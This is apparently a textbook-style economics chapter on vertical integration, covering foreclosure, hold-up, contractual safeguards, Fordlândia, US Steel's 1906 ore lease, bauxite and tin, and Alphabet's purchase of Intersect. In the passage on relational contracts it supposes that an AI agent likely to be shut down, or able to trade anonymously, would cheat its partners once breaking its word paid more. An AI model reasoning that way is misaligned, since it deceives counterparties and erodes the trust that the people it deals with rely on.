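- The monopoly must be secure. A firm that starts by making steel might later open a mine of its own, and an incumbent that refuses to sell it ore can stop it from getting that far.

Martin, Norman and Snyder tested Hart and Tirole's idea in a laboratory, with people playing the firms. Riordan reports that they found private deals made it hard for a monopolist to restrict output, and that merged firms were better at restricting it and earned more. Buyers also often rejected offers that left them very little, so the monopolist could not take everything, contrary to what both the Chicago argument and Hart and Tirole's model assume.

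Foreclosure can happen without a monopoly. In another version of their model, Hart and Tirole considered two mines that together cannot supply all the ore two steelmakers want. A steelmaker that buys one mine sends all its ore to its own furnaces. The other steelmaker loses a source and may close, which would leave the second mine with one customer and little reason to keep investing. The second mine may merge with the second steelmaker to prevent this. Each pair may also rush to merge first, so agents may integrate earlier than their own costs would justify because they expect a rival to do it.

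An integrated firm can also hurt its rivals by making the input more expensive. Suppose a firm uses 100 tonnes of ore, digs 80 itself and buys 20, while its rival buys all 100. If the firm buys more ore than it needs and pushes the price up by 1 per tonne, its usual purchases cost it 20 more and the rival's cost 100 more. The firm can also stop selling ore to outsiders, so that they depend on the remaining mines. This is hard to sustain, because once the other mines raise their prices, the firm could profit by undercutting them. Riordan suggests it might commit itself by building a reputation for never selling to outsiders, or by redesigning the input so it no longer works in rivals' products. Rivals can respond by buying a source of their own or helping a new supplier start up.

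The evidence that Riordan reviews is mixed. Gilbert and Hastings found that an integrated oil refiner charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent petrol stations, as one would expect if it wanted to raise their costs. Cable television companies that owned channels were less likely to carry some competing channels, though they also sold more subscriptions. In cement and concrete, Hortaçsu and Syverson found that prices tended to fall as vertical integration in local markets increased, which suggests that most of the mergers made production cheaper.

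### Telling the motives apart

The purchase of a mine looks much the same whatever the motive, so an observer has to infer the motive from the circumstances. Adaptation is a likely motive if the two sides have specialised assets and keep running into changes that their contract doesn't cover, but an unlikely one if the input is standard and has many sellers. An agent that buys the source of a standard input may still be worried about shortages. If so, it would be expected to consider cheaper protection first, such as a stockpile or a second supplier, and to buy roughly as much capacity as it needs.

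The agent's response to a priority contract is also evidence of its motive. If it only wants to secure its own supply, it should accept a contract that it trusts the supplier to honour. An agent that wants to weaken its rivals would refuse the contract or demand exclusivity, because priority does not stop the supplier from serving others.

Any owner may keep an input to itself during a shortage, so its behaviour when the input is plentiful is better evidence of whether it wants to hurt rivals. An owner with spare ore and no interest in foreclosure will sell to anyone who pays more than the ore costs to dig and deliver. Refusing such sales suggests a wish to hurt rivals, but an owner that sells may have the same wish. In Hart and Tirole's model, if the rival has a second, more expensive source, the merged firm does best by selling the rival as much as that source would, at a slightly lower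 price. Spare capacity is also ambiguous evidence, since an owner may have built it to bargain harder with buyers who are not its competitors.

Hart and Tirole concede that hold-up and foreclosure are hard to distinguish, because both arise in markets with few firms. They would scrutinize most closely the mergers that involve unusually large or efficient firms, since such firms have more to gain from foreclosure but no obvious reason to suffer more from hold-up. They would also worry more about the purchase of a mine that has been selling to many steelmakers than about the purchase of one that has always sold mainly to its new owner.

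Another test is how a merger affects customers further down the chain. Foreclosure should make the final product more expensive, while a merger that solves a contracting problem should make it cheaper. Mullin and Mullin (1996), in *United States Steel's Acquisition of the Great Northern Ore Properties*, applied this test to a 1906 ore lease and found that shares in railways, which were major buyers of steel, rose on the news. The rise reflects the net effect investors expected on steel prices, so it is evidence against foreclosure as the main effect, but it can't show whether the buyer wanted freedom to adapt or a secure supply.

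## What keeps agents trading: safeguards and the costs of ownership

A steelmaker that fears hold-up, shortage or foreclosure may still do best to buy its ore rather than own a mine. Ketokivi and Mahoney, in *Transaction Cost Economics As a Theory of Supply Chain Efficiency*, observe that companies assembling finished products rarely make all the components themselves, let alone produce the raw materials. Contracts can protect a buyer or seller against much of what it fears, and ownership is expensive.

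*The Choice of Organizational Form* (Mahoney, 1990) lists the usual motives for owning a supplier and matches each with a contract that would achieve the same thing if contracts cost nothing to write and enforce. A buyer that worries about supply can insist on a heavy penalty for non-delivery, and one that wants to shut out rivals can sign an exclusive deal. Whether an agent owns or contracts therefore depends on how well the available safeguards work and what they cost, as well as on its motive.

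### Clauses and collateral

A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less. Natural gas contracts often include one. Suppose a miner has opened a mine to supply one steelworks, digs ore at a cost of 10 a tonne and has a contract to sell 100 tonnes a year at 50 a tonne. Without the clause, the steelmaker can threaten to stop buying and push the price down towards 10, since the miner has no other customer. If the steelmaker has to pay for at least 80 tonnes, carrying out the threat would cost it 4,000 a year and leave it without ore. The clause protects the miner's investment, but it makes the steelmaker pay for ore it may not need in a slump and doesn't protect it against late deliveries or poor ore.

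Price indexing ties the price to published figures that neither side controls, such as the cost of diesel. If diesel counts for 40 per cent of the formula and wages for 60 per cent, a 20 per cent rise in diesel and a 5 per cent rise in wages raise the price of ore by 11 per cent without negotiation. An industry index lets the supplier keep whatever it saves, whereas Fisher Body's cost-plus formula rewarded higher spending. But an index can drift away from conditions at a particular mine. If the mine's costs rise by 30 per cent while the index rises by 11, the miner has a reason to reopen the contract.

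A party can also post collateral, which economists call a hostage, and forfeit it for breaking the contract. In the earlier shortage example, a supplier could gain 70 by breaking a contract and selling to a desperate buyer. A bond of more than 70 would make that breach unprofitable, even for a supplier that cared nothing for future business. But whoever holds the bond may invent a breach to keep it. The parties can avoid this by leaving the bond with a third party, or by choosing a hostage that matters to the giver but is worth little to the holder. Collateral also ties up money. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, a bond of 100 costs 8 a year. If the supplier passes that cost on through a higher price, the buyer might find it cheaper to own the source.

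### Paying for a second supplier

A buyer with two capable suppliers has less to fear from either of them. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, modelled a buyer that can subsidise a second supplier's entry. In their model, a buyer and a lone supplier each commit to a tough demand before they talk, and the deal collapses if both commitments hold. If each commitment holds half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail. When two suppliers compete, the buyer can go to the other if one holds out, so neither gains by holding out and the talks always succeed.

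Suppose a plant costs 11 and can always earn 10 from standard work. The buyer has a special order that turns out to be worth 30 half the time and nothing otherwise. With one independent supplier, whenever the order is worth 30, the buyer and supplier have to bargain over the extra 20 from switching the plant to it. A quarter of those talks fail, so the two sides lose 2.5 on average.

If the buyer owns the plant, it can order the special work. But in this model the profit from standard work goes to the people who run the plant, so the owner has to bargain with them whenever standard work is the better use. They bargain over a gain of 10, and the average loss from bargaining is 1.25. A second independent plant would remove the need to bargain. It would cost 11 and earn 10, a net loss of only 1, so it is the best choice here. If plants cost 13, the second one would lose 3 and ownership would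 be better.

The buyer may also subsidise a second supplier even when this is wasteful overall, because competition lets the buyer keep more of the gain. The method works only if a second supplier could do the job, which is more likely if the buyer uses general-purpose equipment. Ketokivi and Mahoney point out that such equipment is usually less productive but may still cost less in total if it saves enough on dealing with suppliers.

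The strategy researcher Harrigan found less ownership in uncertain markets, which seems to contradict Williamson. Mahoney uses the same possibility to explain this finding. Williamson's prediction holds the degree of specialisation fixed, but firms in uncertain markets may choose less specialised equipment.

### When an option protects an investment

An option gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at a price agreed in advance. The earlier supplier could spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, but would recover only 6 in later bargaining. Suppose the two agree on an option at 15 before the supplier decides. If the supplier adapts the unit, the buyer pays 15 for something worth 22, and the supplier earns 7 after its costs. If the supplier does nothing, the buyer will not pay 15 for something worth 10, and the supplier earns nothing. The supplier therefore adapts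 the unit, even though no court could check the work.

The option protects the investment when

the larger of (cost of the investment, unadapted value) < option price < adapted value

If the price were above 22, the buyer would never use the option. If it were below 10, the buyer would purchase whether or not the supplier adapted, so the supplier would not spend the 8 on adapting. The price must also exceed the cost of adapting, or the supplier would lose money by doing so. In this example any price between 10 and 22 works, but if adapting cost 11, the price would have to be above 11.

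This argument assumes that the buyer cannot purchase the unit after letting the option lapse. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2006), in *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?*, explain why that assumption often fails. Both sides still gain from a sale after the option has lapsed, so the buyer can let it lapse, bargain anew and pay 11 instead of 15. A supplier that foresees this has the same incentives as it would without the option, and does not adapt the unit. Maskin and Moore proved that no contract can secure the investment in this situation if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation.

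An outsider could restore the incentive without knowing whether the supplier had done the work. In a version of Rosenkranz and Schmitz's scheme, the government covers half the price the supplier receives. Each extra dollar for the supplier then costs the buyer only 50 cents, so with equal bargaining power the two agree on a price equal to the unit's full value. The supplier would receive 22 for an adapted unit and 10 for an unadapted one, so it would adapt. The government would have to fund the subsidy, for instance through a fixed tax on the supplier.

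Contracts work better when an investment benefits the party that makes it, such as when a supplier buys a machine that lowers its own costs. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) showed that in the standard model of such investments, a simple option contract can produce efficient investment despite renegotiation. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on that decision, so a court only has to verify delivery.

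People may also be less ruthless than the theory assumes. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) found that options raised investment among human subjects. However, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents that could renegotiate did not invest.

### Promises that no court enforces

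Where contracts leave gaps, a buyer and a supplier can still rely on a relational contract, provided that both value their future dealings enough. Suppose one of them could gain something today by cheating, and the other would then end the relationship. The cheat loses the yearly value of the relationship next year, the year after and so on. If d is the weight it puts on next year compared with this one, those losses are worth d + d² + d³ and so on, times the yearly value, which adds up to d/(1 − d) times the yearly value. The party therefore keeps its word if

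gain from cheating ≤ d/(1 − d) × yearly value of the relationship

With a gain of 10 and a yearly value of 2, d/(1 − d) must be at least 5, so d must be at least 0.83. The weight d reflects both interest and the chance that the relationship will end for some other reason. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this promise holds only if the relationship has at least an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving each year.

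Short-lived agents have trouble meeting this condition. If an AI agent has a 30 per cent chance each year of being shut down or replaced, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to it, d is at most 0.7. The same relationship then deters it from cheating only when the gain is less than about 4.7. The problem is worse if everyone knows when the agent will stop. It has no reason to keep its word in the final year, so its partner won't trust it then. The agent therefore has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

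Anonymity also removes the value of keeping a trading relationship. Each year, that value is what a party earns from the relationship minus what it could earn after losing it. An agent that can cheat under one name and find an equally good partner under another loses nothing, however much it cares about the future. Such agents can still use collateral or trade in the name of a longer-lived principal with a reputation to lose. Otherwise, they have to rely on spot purchases, enforceable contracts or control of the inputs.

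Formal and informal safeguards can also support each other. If a contract imposes damages of 6 on the cheat, the gain in the example falls from 10 to 4, and the promise holds for any d above two-thirds. Klein argues that firms often write contract terms so that a limited reputation can deter cheating in more situations. The self-enforcing range is his term for the conditions under which neither side gains by cheating. A hold-up happens when an unexpected change pushes the relationship outside that range, even if nobody lied at the start. Each side also can't easily see how much the other values the future. The economist Halac gives the example of IBM, which in the 1990s abandoned its unwritten policy of avoiding layoffs.

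### What ownership costs

Ownership weakens incentives because the person running a source no longer keeps everything it earns. An independent miner keeps every dollar he saves, but a salaried manager with a 10 per cent bonus keeps only 10 cents of it, so he will not bother to save a dollar if doing so takes effort he values at 30 cents. Mahoney adds that a division with a guaranteed internal customer feels less pressure to control its costs, and that divisions may keep buying from each other as a favour when an outsider would be cheaper. Klein thinks this loss of incentive is presumably why General Motors did not take over Fisher Body completely in 1919.

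Williamson argued that an owner cannot avoid this cost by promising to treat the mine as independent and step in only when that raises total profit, a policy he called selective intervention. The promise is not credible because an owner with the power to step in when it helps both sides can also step in when it helps only itself, for instance by lowering the internal price of ore or charging head-office expenses to the mine. If owners could credibly make this promise, owning a supplier would never be worse than buying from it, and firms could grow without limit.

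An informal promise doesn't solve the problem either, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* (2001). Suppose the market value of the ore suddenly rises by 100. An independent miner can collect the increase by selling to someone else. A mine manager can't, because the steelmaker already owns the ore. If the steelmaker had promised to pay him the market price, it could gain 100 by refusing. With a d of 0.83, it would keep the promise only if its relationship with the manager were worth at least 20 a year. Their *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001) argues more generally that ownership changes each side's temptation to cheat, so agents may choose who owns an asset partly to make their promises easier to keep.

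A buyer that makes its own input may also lose the supplier's scale. If a smelter reaches its lowest cost at 100 tonnes a day and its owner needs 40, the owner must run it well below capacity or find outside customers for the rest. Those customers may be competitors that don't want to depend on the owner. The owner also gives up expertise, because an independent supplier learns from serving many customers. Ketokivi and Mahoney mention the small businesses that leave storage and delivery to Amazon, which earned $33 billion from services to outside sellers in 2017.

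Finally, ownership ties up capital. A mine that costs 500 million dollars uses money that might earn 8 per cent elsewhere, or 40 million a year, before any operating costs. Mahoney notes that this cost hurts small firms most. Leaving is also harder for an owner. A buyer that no longer needs ore can stop ordering once its contract ends, but an owner has to sell or close the mine, and managers committed to a project may be slow to admit that it has failed.

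### Fordlândia

Henry Ford's rubber plantations in Brazil show several of these costs. In the early 1920s, British and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia dominated the world's rubber supply. A British plan restricted sales, and the London price rose from 85 pounds a ton in 1922 to 320 in 1925 (Exenberger 2009, *No Idea of Sustainability?*). Ford's company had recently been making around two million vehicles a year. It owned sources of timber, iron and coal, but not rubber.

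In July 1927, Ford obtained a million hectares on the Tapajós river in the Amazon. The Henry Ford museum's history of the project, *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* (2025), says the company expected to grow enough rubber there for the tyres of two million cars a year. But a rubber plantation takes seven to ten years to start producing. The price of rubber had fallen to 94 pounds by 1929, and in 1932 it reached 21. The shortage that had prompted the investment ended before the trees could produce any rubber.

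The company also knew almost nothing about growing rubber. The first manager of the settlement, Fordlândia, was a ship's captain, and the company did not hire a rubber expert until 1933. By then insects and leaf blight had killed almost all of the company's more than one million trees, and Ford had spent about 7 million dollars. In 1934 the company moved its main operation downriver to Belterra. The plantations produced small amounts of rubber in the 1930s, but they charged the parent company more than the world price for it.

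A severe shortage finally came in 1942, when Japan occupied most of the rubber-growing areas of South-East Asia. Ford's plantations produced 750 tons of latex that year, while the company needed 38,000 tons a year. Exenberger calculates that they had produced less than 2,000 tons in total by 1945, enough for about 500 tons of rubber. His best guess for the total investment is 20 million dollars, within a range of 6 to 30 million. In 1945 the company sold the plantations to the Brazilian government for 250,000 dollars, at a loss of 7.8 million on their book value.

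In the mid-1920s an expert suggested that Ford set up trading posts along the rivers and buy wild rubber as long as it was profitable. Exenberger thinks this advice turned out to be right, but that the fear of a shortage was reasonable at the time. Firestone, the tyre company, started a plantation in Liberia in the same decade with relative success, so Fordlândia is not evidence that owning a source of rubber was bound to fail. Ford entered a business he didn't understand, in a region where the rubber tree's diseases were native.

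Ford also persisted long after the project stopped making commercial sense. Exenberger attributes this partly to Ford's confidence and his liking for self-sufficiency, which resembles the taste for command that Coase set aside as an explanation for why firms exist. Ford could afford it because the plantations were less than 1 per cent of the company's value. His grandson took over the company in September 1945 and sold the plantations within three months. Agents that own too much may eventually lose out to competitors, but a rich one can keep funding an unprofitable source for years.

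### Staying separate, and owning only a part

Even a highly specialised input may be better left to an independent supplier. In *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration*, Ruzzier (2009) accepts that many studies support Williamson's prediction that ownership is more common where assets are more specific, but offers a model to explain the exceptions. The model centres on a supplier's choice between working on what its customer needs and working on what would attract other customers.

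Suppose the supplier and the buyer split their gains equally. The supplier's price rises by half of any increase in the unit's value to the buyer, and by half of any increase in what others would pay. A week spent on the buyer's needs adds 4 to the unit's value to the buyer and earns the supplier 2. If the unit is fairly standard, a week spent making it attractive to others might raise their offers by 5 and earn the supplier 2.5. The supplier therefore spends the week making the unit attractive to others, even though the original buyer gets it anyway and the effort only improves the supplier's bargaining position.

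If the unit is highly specialised, the same week might raise outside offers by only 1 and earn the supplier 0.5, so the supplier works on the buyer's needs instead. A buyer that owned the supplier's business could end the wasted effort by forbidding outside sales. That is a reason to own the source of the fairly standard unit, but owning the source of the specialised one would prevent little waste and still weaken incentives.

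An agent can also make part of what it needs and buy the rest, which economists call tapered integration. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for example, have owned some of their bottlers and relied on independent ones elsewhere. Carlton's distinction between steady and irregular demand gives one reason. If a steelmaker needs between 60 and 100 tonnes of ore a day, a mine that can produce 60 is always busy, while one that can produce 100 would often be partly idle. Similarly, an AI agent could own enough computing power for its steady work and rent more at peak times.

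Partial ownership also strengthens the agent's bargaining position. The agent knows what production costs, so a supplier can't easily exaggerate its own costs, and a supplier that stops deliveries cuts off only part of the input. The agent's own managers, meanwhile, have to match the price that outsiders charge. But partial ownership raises costs if the agent's plant is too small to be efficient, or if outside suppliers charge more for irregular orders. Some inputs can't be divided this way. A refinery served by a single pipeline, for example, would have to build a whole second pipeline to carry even part of its oil.

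## Cases: iron ore, bauxite and tin, and electricity for data centres

An agent can also control a source by leasing it, without owning any part of it. In October 1906, United States Steel leased the last large block of ore on Minnesota's Mesabi Range that no mining company yet held. The lease started a decades-long argument about foreclosure. US Steel let its shareholders read the terms of the lease, so economists have been able to check both sides of the argument against those terms.

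### US Steel's ore lease

US Steel made more than half of the country's steel. In 1906 the *Wall Street Journal* estimated that the company held 600 million tons of Mesabi ore, the Great Northern Railway 500 million, and everyone else 200 million. People in the industry distrusted these figures because nobody had explored the range thoroughly. The ore was soft and lay near the surface, so miners could load it straight from an open pit into railway cars.

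Mullin and Mullin describe the terms US Steel agreed with James J. Hill, president of the Great Northern railway, after years of on-and-off talks. US Steel would pay a royalty of 85 cents for each ton it dug, rising by 3.4 cents a year. That rate applied to ore containing 59 per cent iron and fell by 4.82 cents for each percentage point below that. All the ore had to travel on the Great Northern, at 80 cents a ton.

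US Steel also had to pay royalties on at least 750,000 tons in 1907. This minimum rose by 750,000 tons a year until it reached 8.25 million tons in 1917, and then stayed there. If US Steel dug less than the minimum, it still had to pay royalties on the full minimum, but could dig the missing ore in a later year. By 1917 the royalty would have risen to about $1.19 a ton, so US Steel would have owed about $9.8 million that year even if it dug nothing. US Steel, but not the railway, could end the lease on 1 January 1915 by giving two years' notice.

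The royalty was more than three times the range's 1902 to 1906 average of 26 cents. The Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that investigated large companies, called it "absolutely unprecedented". The only reasonable explanation the Bureau could think of was foreclosure, meaning that US Steel wanted to keep the ore from independent steelmakers and from Hill himself, who might have used it to start a rival steel company.

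But US Steel could pay this royalty and still make a profit. Getting a ton of Mesabi ore to a port on Lake Erie cost 2.45 dollars on average, including an ordinary royalty of 26 cents, and even the cheaper grade sold there for 3.50. With a royalty of 85 cents instead, the cost rises to 3.04 dollars. The royalty due in 1917 would have raised it to 3.38, leaving very little profit unless ore became more expensive or US Steel found a cheaper way to dig it.

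US Steel expected to mine more cheaply because its own plots and the railway's were intermixed on the western part of the range, so a single operator could work neighbouring plots as one large pit. It first had to spend heavily. Mullin and Mullin estimate that it spent about 8 million dollars developing mines on the leased land, whereas its 1901 books had shown only about 9 million for improvements to all its ore properties. It also built a 1.4-million-dollar plant to wash sandy ore, which could turn ore with as little as 36 per cent iron into a concentrate with about 57 per cent. The railway laid branch lines to the pits and enlarged its docks. Its ore cars were short, to fit those docks, and Hill testified that they were useless for anything else.

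Each side's investment therefore exposed it to hold-up by the other, and several terms of the lease reduced that risk. The minimum payments meant that the railway would recover at least some of its spending even if US Steel dug nothing. The freight rate gave the railway a reason to keep its side of the lease. The railway spent about 30 cents to haul each ton and made a profit of about 50 cents, or over 4 million dollars a year at the 1917 minimum. If it failed to provide enough track and cars, US Steel could use another carrier until it did, and the railway would lose that profit. Mullin and Mullin compare the arrangement to a performance bond.

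### What investors expected

These terms show that the lease could have been efficient, but US Steel might still have signed it to hurt its rivals. Rival steelmakers' share prices would fall in either case, because foreclosure would deprive them of ore and efficiency would leave them facing a lower-cost competitor. Mullin and Mullin therefore relied on the share prices of steel's customers, who gain only if steel becomes cheaper. The largest customers were the railways, for which steel made up about a tenth of operating costs.

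Mullin and Mullin used 48 weeks of prices to estimate how each group of shares normally moved with the market. They then measured how far each group departed from that pattern in the week US Steel and the railway announced the lease.

| Shares | Excess return | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | +4.1% | 1.99 |
| 39 railways, without the Great Northern | +0.96% | 1.84 |
| Rival steelmakers | −1.2% | −0.77 |
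| Great Northern preferred shares | −1.4% | −0.63 |

The t-statistic divides a result by its estimated random error, and economists usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. US Steel's rise just reaches that standard, which suggests that the announcement contained news. The railways' rise falls slightly short, though it passes the weaker test for a gain alone rather than a move in either direction. Since steel was only a tenth of the railways' costs, even a small rise in their shares implies that investors expected a much larger fall in the price of steel.

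The Great Northern's share price fell even though the company had just signed a profitable lease, because only its preferred shares traded publicly and investors expected the ore profits to go to holders of its common shares.

A buyer that gains control of a scarce input can still lose money if it pays too much. McKinsey Quarterly's *When and when not to vertically integrate* gives the example of Australian concrete makers that bought profitable quarries. One of them paid about twenty times yearly cash flow for a small quarrying and concrete business, which gave it a return of 5 per cent on capital that cost about 10 per cent. The rise in US Steel's shares suggests that investors did not think the company had overpaid, despite the royalty.

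The railway result has several weaknesses. It rests on a single week, so any other good news for railways that week would look the same in the data. Newspapers had already reported many of the terms, so the returns reflect only what investors had not yet guessed. Railways also carried steel and its raw materials, so their shares might have risen because investors expected more freight. Mullin and Mullin reply that more freight would also mean more steel, and so lower prices. Half the companies in the market index were also railways, and Mullin and Mullin had to correct for this by using companies that had little to do with steel.

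In an earlier study with George Mullin, they found that railway shares also rose on news that made a break-up of US Steel more likely. This suggests that railway shares respond to expected steel prices and that investors thought US Steel was keeping those prices high. If both studies are right, a company with market power signed a lease that made its product cheaper.

### Reading the motive from the terms

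The form of payment is also evidence against foreclosure. A company that wanted to leave the ore in the ground would have done better to pay a flat yearly rent. US Steel instead agreed to minimum royalties, which encouraged digging because once it owed the royalty on a ton, it could dig that ton without paying any more for the ore. It used similar terms in its coal contracts, although coal was too abundant for anyone to hope to foreclose it.

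These terms are weaker evidence against a milder form of foreclosure, in which US Steel mined the ore for its own furnaces and sold none to rivals. Mullin and Mullin point out that the company's total ore production rose from 18.5 million tons in 1905 to 25.2 million in 1910. But the lease required only 3 million tons in 1910, and US Steel fell behind its minimums in the early years, so most of that growth probably came from other mines.

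The lease ended for political reasons. In May 1911 the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate US Steel, and in July the Bureau of Corporations reported that the company had a "monopolistic influence" that rested mainly on its ore. In October, more than a year before it had to give notice, US Steel announced that it would leave the lease at the earliest possible date. The Justice Department still sued to break up the company that month. The department lost in the district court, which mentioned the cancellation when it found that US Steel's ore gave it no monopoly. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1920.

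When the lease ended, the trustees who now held the railway's ore lands took over the eight mines that US Steel had developed, five of them nearly exhausted. They leased most of the land to smaller companies. These leases again set minimum tonnages, and some required the company to build a washing plant. The companies were too small to foreclose competitors, which supports the view that the terms were meant to protect investment.

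### Control without purchase

US Steel leased the land and never bought it. The lease let it choose where to dig, how to develop the mines and whether to use the ore or sell it. On land that the railway owned outright, US Steel kept these rights until the good ore ran out, unless it chose to leave first. The railway had little say over the ore but still decided how to run its trains. In Grossman and Hart's terms, each side had residual control over the part of the business where its own investment mattered most.

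The deal was a lease partly because the railway owned only about half of the 39,000 acres outright. Mullin and Mullin suggest another reason. If US Steel had bought the land first and negotiated freight later, it would have sunk its money into mines that depended on the railway. A contract of sale could also have fixed the freight rate, but it would not have given US Steel the option to return the mines, which was valuable because nobody knew how much ore they held. The lease was US Steel's largest ore deal since its foundation, and a measure of the company's power based only on its purchases would have left it out.

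### Bauxite and tin

In aluminium, by contrast, companies usually owned the mines. A refinery dissolves crushed bauxite ore in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, a white powder, and a smelter then separates the metal with an electric current. Bauxite used for metal is typically 40 to 60 per cent alumina, 1 to 15 per cent silica and 7 to 30 per cent iron oxide, according to *Aluminum Industry* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1990). According to McKinsey Quarterly, companies design each refinery for the bauxite it will use, and switching to another is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Refining also removes 60 to 70 per cent of the ore's volume, so building the refinery near the mine is usually cheaper than shipping the waste.

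Once built, a bauxite mine and its refinery depend on each other, like the power plants and coal mines that Joskow studied. McKinsey Quarterly reported in the early 1990s that about 90 per cent of bauxite transactions took place within one company or through a close substitute, such as a joint venture. The figure combines the two, so it shows that companies avoided ordinary trade in bauxite but not that they needed full ownership.

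Tin ore is easier to trade. Miners can concentrate much of it near the mine until it is mostly tin, which makes it cheap to ship relative to its value, and many smelters can use it. *Upstream vertical integration in the aluminum and tin industries* (Hennart, 1988) compares how the two industries choose between coordinating through the market and within a firm. Williamson's theory predicts that mines and smelters will share an owner less often in tin, because a miner who can sell to several smelters has little to fear from any one of them.

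The history of tin only partly fits this prediction. Tin mining and smelting became more integrated during the 1920s, according to *Tin cartel*, an economic history of the industry. Integration allowed tighter control of the world's supply but made the industry less able to adjust to the market. Firms seem to have integrated more to gain market power than to escape hold-up. The loss of flexibility also conflicts with Williamson's view that common ownership makes adjustment easier, though he expects this only where assets are specialised.

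Market power is a possible explanation for aluminium as well. Six companies (Alcoa, Alcan, Reynolds, Kaiser, Pechiney and Alusuisse) owned or controlled most of the world's bauxite production for much of the period after the Second World War. They sold their surplus raw materials selectively so that they could decide "who their competition would be", as the Office of Technology Assessment puts it.

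With so little bauxite and alumina for sale, a newcomer had to enter every stage at once. McKinsey Quarterly puts the cost at 2 billion dollars in 1988 prices. The newcomer would also have added about 4 per cent to world capacity in an industry growing by about 5 per cent a year, and would have needed buyers for all of it immediately. Specificity explains why a refinery and its mine should have the same owner, but not why six companies should control most of the mines.

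The 1970s offer a rough test of the two explanations. Governments of bauxite-producing countries imposed levies on the ore and acquired stakes in the mining companies. Some nationalised mines, which counts as taking where the owners did not agree. In 1974 the producing countries formed an association, encouraged by OPEC's success in quadrupling the price of oil. Some also built more refineries, and Australia and Brazil came to mine, refine and smelt on a large scale. The six companies' share of aluminium production outside the socialist countries fell from 84.5 per cent in 1955 to 57 per cent in 1981.

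About three-quarters of that fall had happened by 1972, before the producers' association existed, so the new policies cannot explain most of it. Rising costs and slower growth then led the six to pursue different strategies, and in the late 1970s London Metal Exchange prices replaced those the six had set. Newcomers overcame the cost of entry by forming joint ventures.

Most bauxite still moved between partners that had tied themselves together after the six companies lost control of the industry; McKinsey Quarterly's 90 per cent figure dates from this later period. Observers at the time wondered whether state-owned mines would create a free market in the ore. Ordinary trade should have become common if companies had integrated mainly to keep rivals out. That it did not suggests that specificity was the more lasting reason for control, because a refinery built for one bauxite still needed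 that bauxite under new owners. Market power helps explain why so few companies once had so much control.

### Electricity for Google's data centres

Electricity is one of the most expensive inputs in aluminium smelting and has become one of the scarcest for companies that run AI systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a useful case because it has tried almost every arrangement between a simple contract and full ownership.

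For years Google relied mainly on contracts. On Alphabet's *Data Center Energy Strategy Call* (2025), Amanda Peterson Corio, who leads Google's energy team, told investors that the company had signed more than 170 agreements since 2010 to buy over 22 gigawatts of clean energy. She preferred to connect both data centres and power plants to the public grid. A grid pools many plants, so it costs less and has spare supply if one fails. Williamson saw the same advantage in an outside supplier with many customers. But in many places the grid's power lines had no spare capacity, and other places had too few power plants.

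Google's solution in some of these places was to put new power plants next to new data centres. Its partner was Intersect, which develops renewable energy and data centre sites, and their first announced joint site was under construction in Haskell County, Texas. A power plant that serves only the data centre beside it is as specialised as a mine-mouth coal plant. Google planned to connect such sites to the grid eventually, which would reduce the danger of hold-up because the plant could then sell to other customers and the data centre could buy from other suppliers.

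Alphabet (2025) announced on 22 December that it would buy Intersect for 4.75 billion dollars in cash and take on its debt. Google already owned a minority stake. Alphabet (2026) reported in its second-quarter accounts that it completed the purchase on 10 March for 5.9 billion dollars after adjustments.

The purchase left out a large part of Intersect's business. Alphabet bought the staff and several gigawatts of projects that Intersect was developing or building with Google, but not the plants Intersect was already running in Texas or any of its assets in California. Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition* (2026) reports that Intersect's main shareholders, including Google, moved the grid-connected power business into a new company, IPX Power.

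These exclusions make foreclosure an unlikely motive. Hart and Tirole worried most about a buyer acquiring a source that had been supplying many others. Alphabet mostly bought projects meant for Google, and the plants that served other customers stayed with other owners.

### Why Google bought a developer

Alphabet (2026) discussed its reasons on another call with investors, on 12 November. Peterson Corio said that shortages on the grid and in supply chains had led Google to focus on "speed, scale, and delivery certainty", and on how to gain "more direct control of our pipelines", meaning its planned projects. She also called Intersect an in-house development team.

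These remarks fit two of the conditions that favour control. One is fear of a shortage, although Google seems to have worried more about when the electricity would arrive than about its price. The other is the need to adapt. A power plant and the data centre beside it have to be ready at about the same time, so if one falls behind, the builders of both may have to change their plans, which is easier when one company owns both. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had said the purchase would help the company build power plants "in lockstep" with data centres.

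Delay is expensive at this scale. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had 122.8 billion dollars of property and equipment that was not yet in service. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, delaying all of it by a month would cost about 800 million dollars. At the same rate, tying up the 5.9 billion that Alphabet paid for Intersect costs about 470 million a year, as much as delaying all that property and equipment by two and a half weeks. The comparison is rough, since a single developer cannot speed up every project and many of those assets were not waiting for electricity. But a company can gain from owning a developer if this reduces delays, even if the electricity is no cheaper.

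The cost of negotiating seems to have mattered less. Google told investors in November that a standardised process had cut the time it needs to agree a power purchase by roughly 80 per cent. If slow negotiations had been the main problem, this change should have made ownership less attractive. Even with a faster agreement, a buyer may still have to wait for the plant to be built.

Google may also have wanted Intersect's team. General Motors bought into Fisher Body partly to obtain the Fisher brothers' skills, and Alphabet listed the team among the things it was buying when it announced the Intersect deal. Alphabet recorded 2.2 billion dollars of the price as goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays above the net value of the assets and debts it can list separately. This is consistent with paying for skill and speed, but Alphabet could also have overpaid.

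Political pressure may also have given Google a reason to want control of its electricity supply in 2026. Peterson Corio described growing local concern about data centres and electricity bills, and said that Google would pay for all the electricity it used and bring new power plants where market rules allowed. A company with its own developer can keep that promise more easily. In 1911, by contrast, political pressure led US Steel to give up control of its ore.

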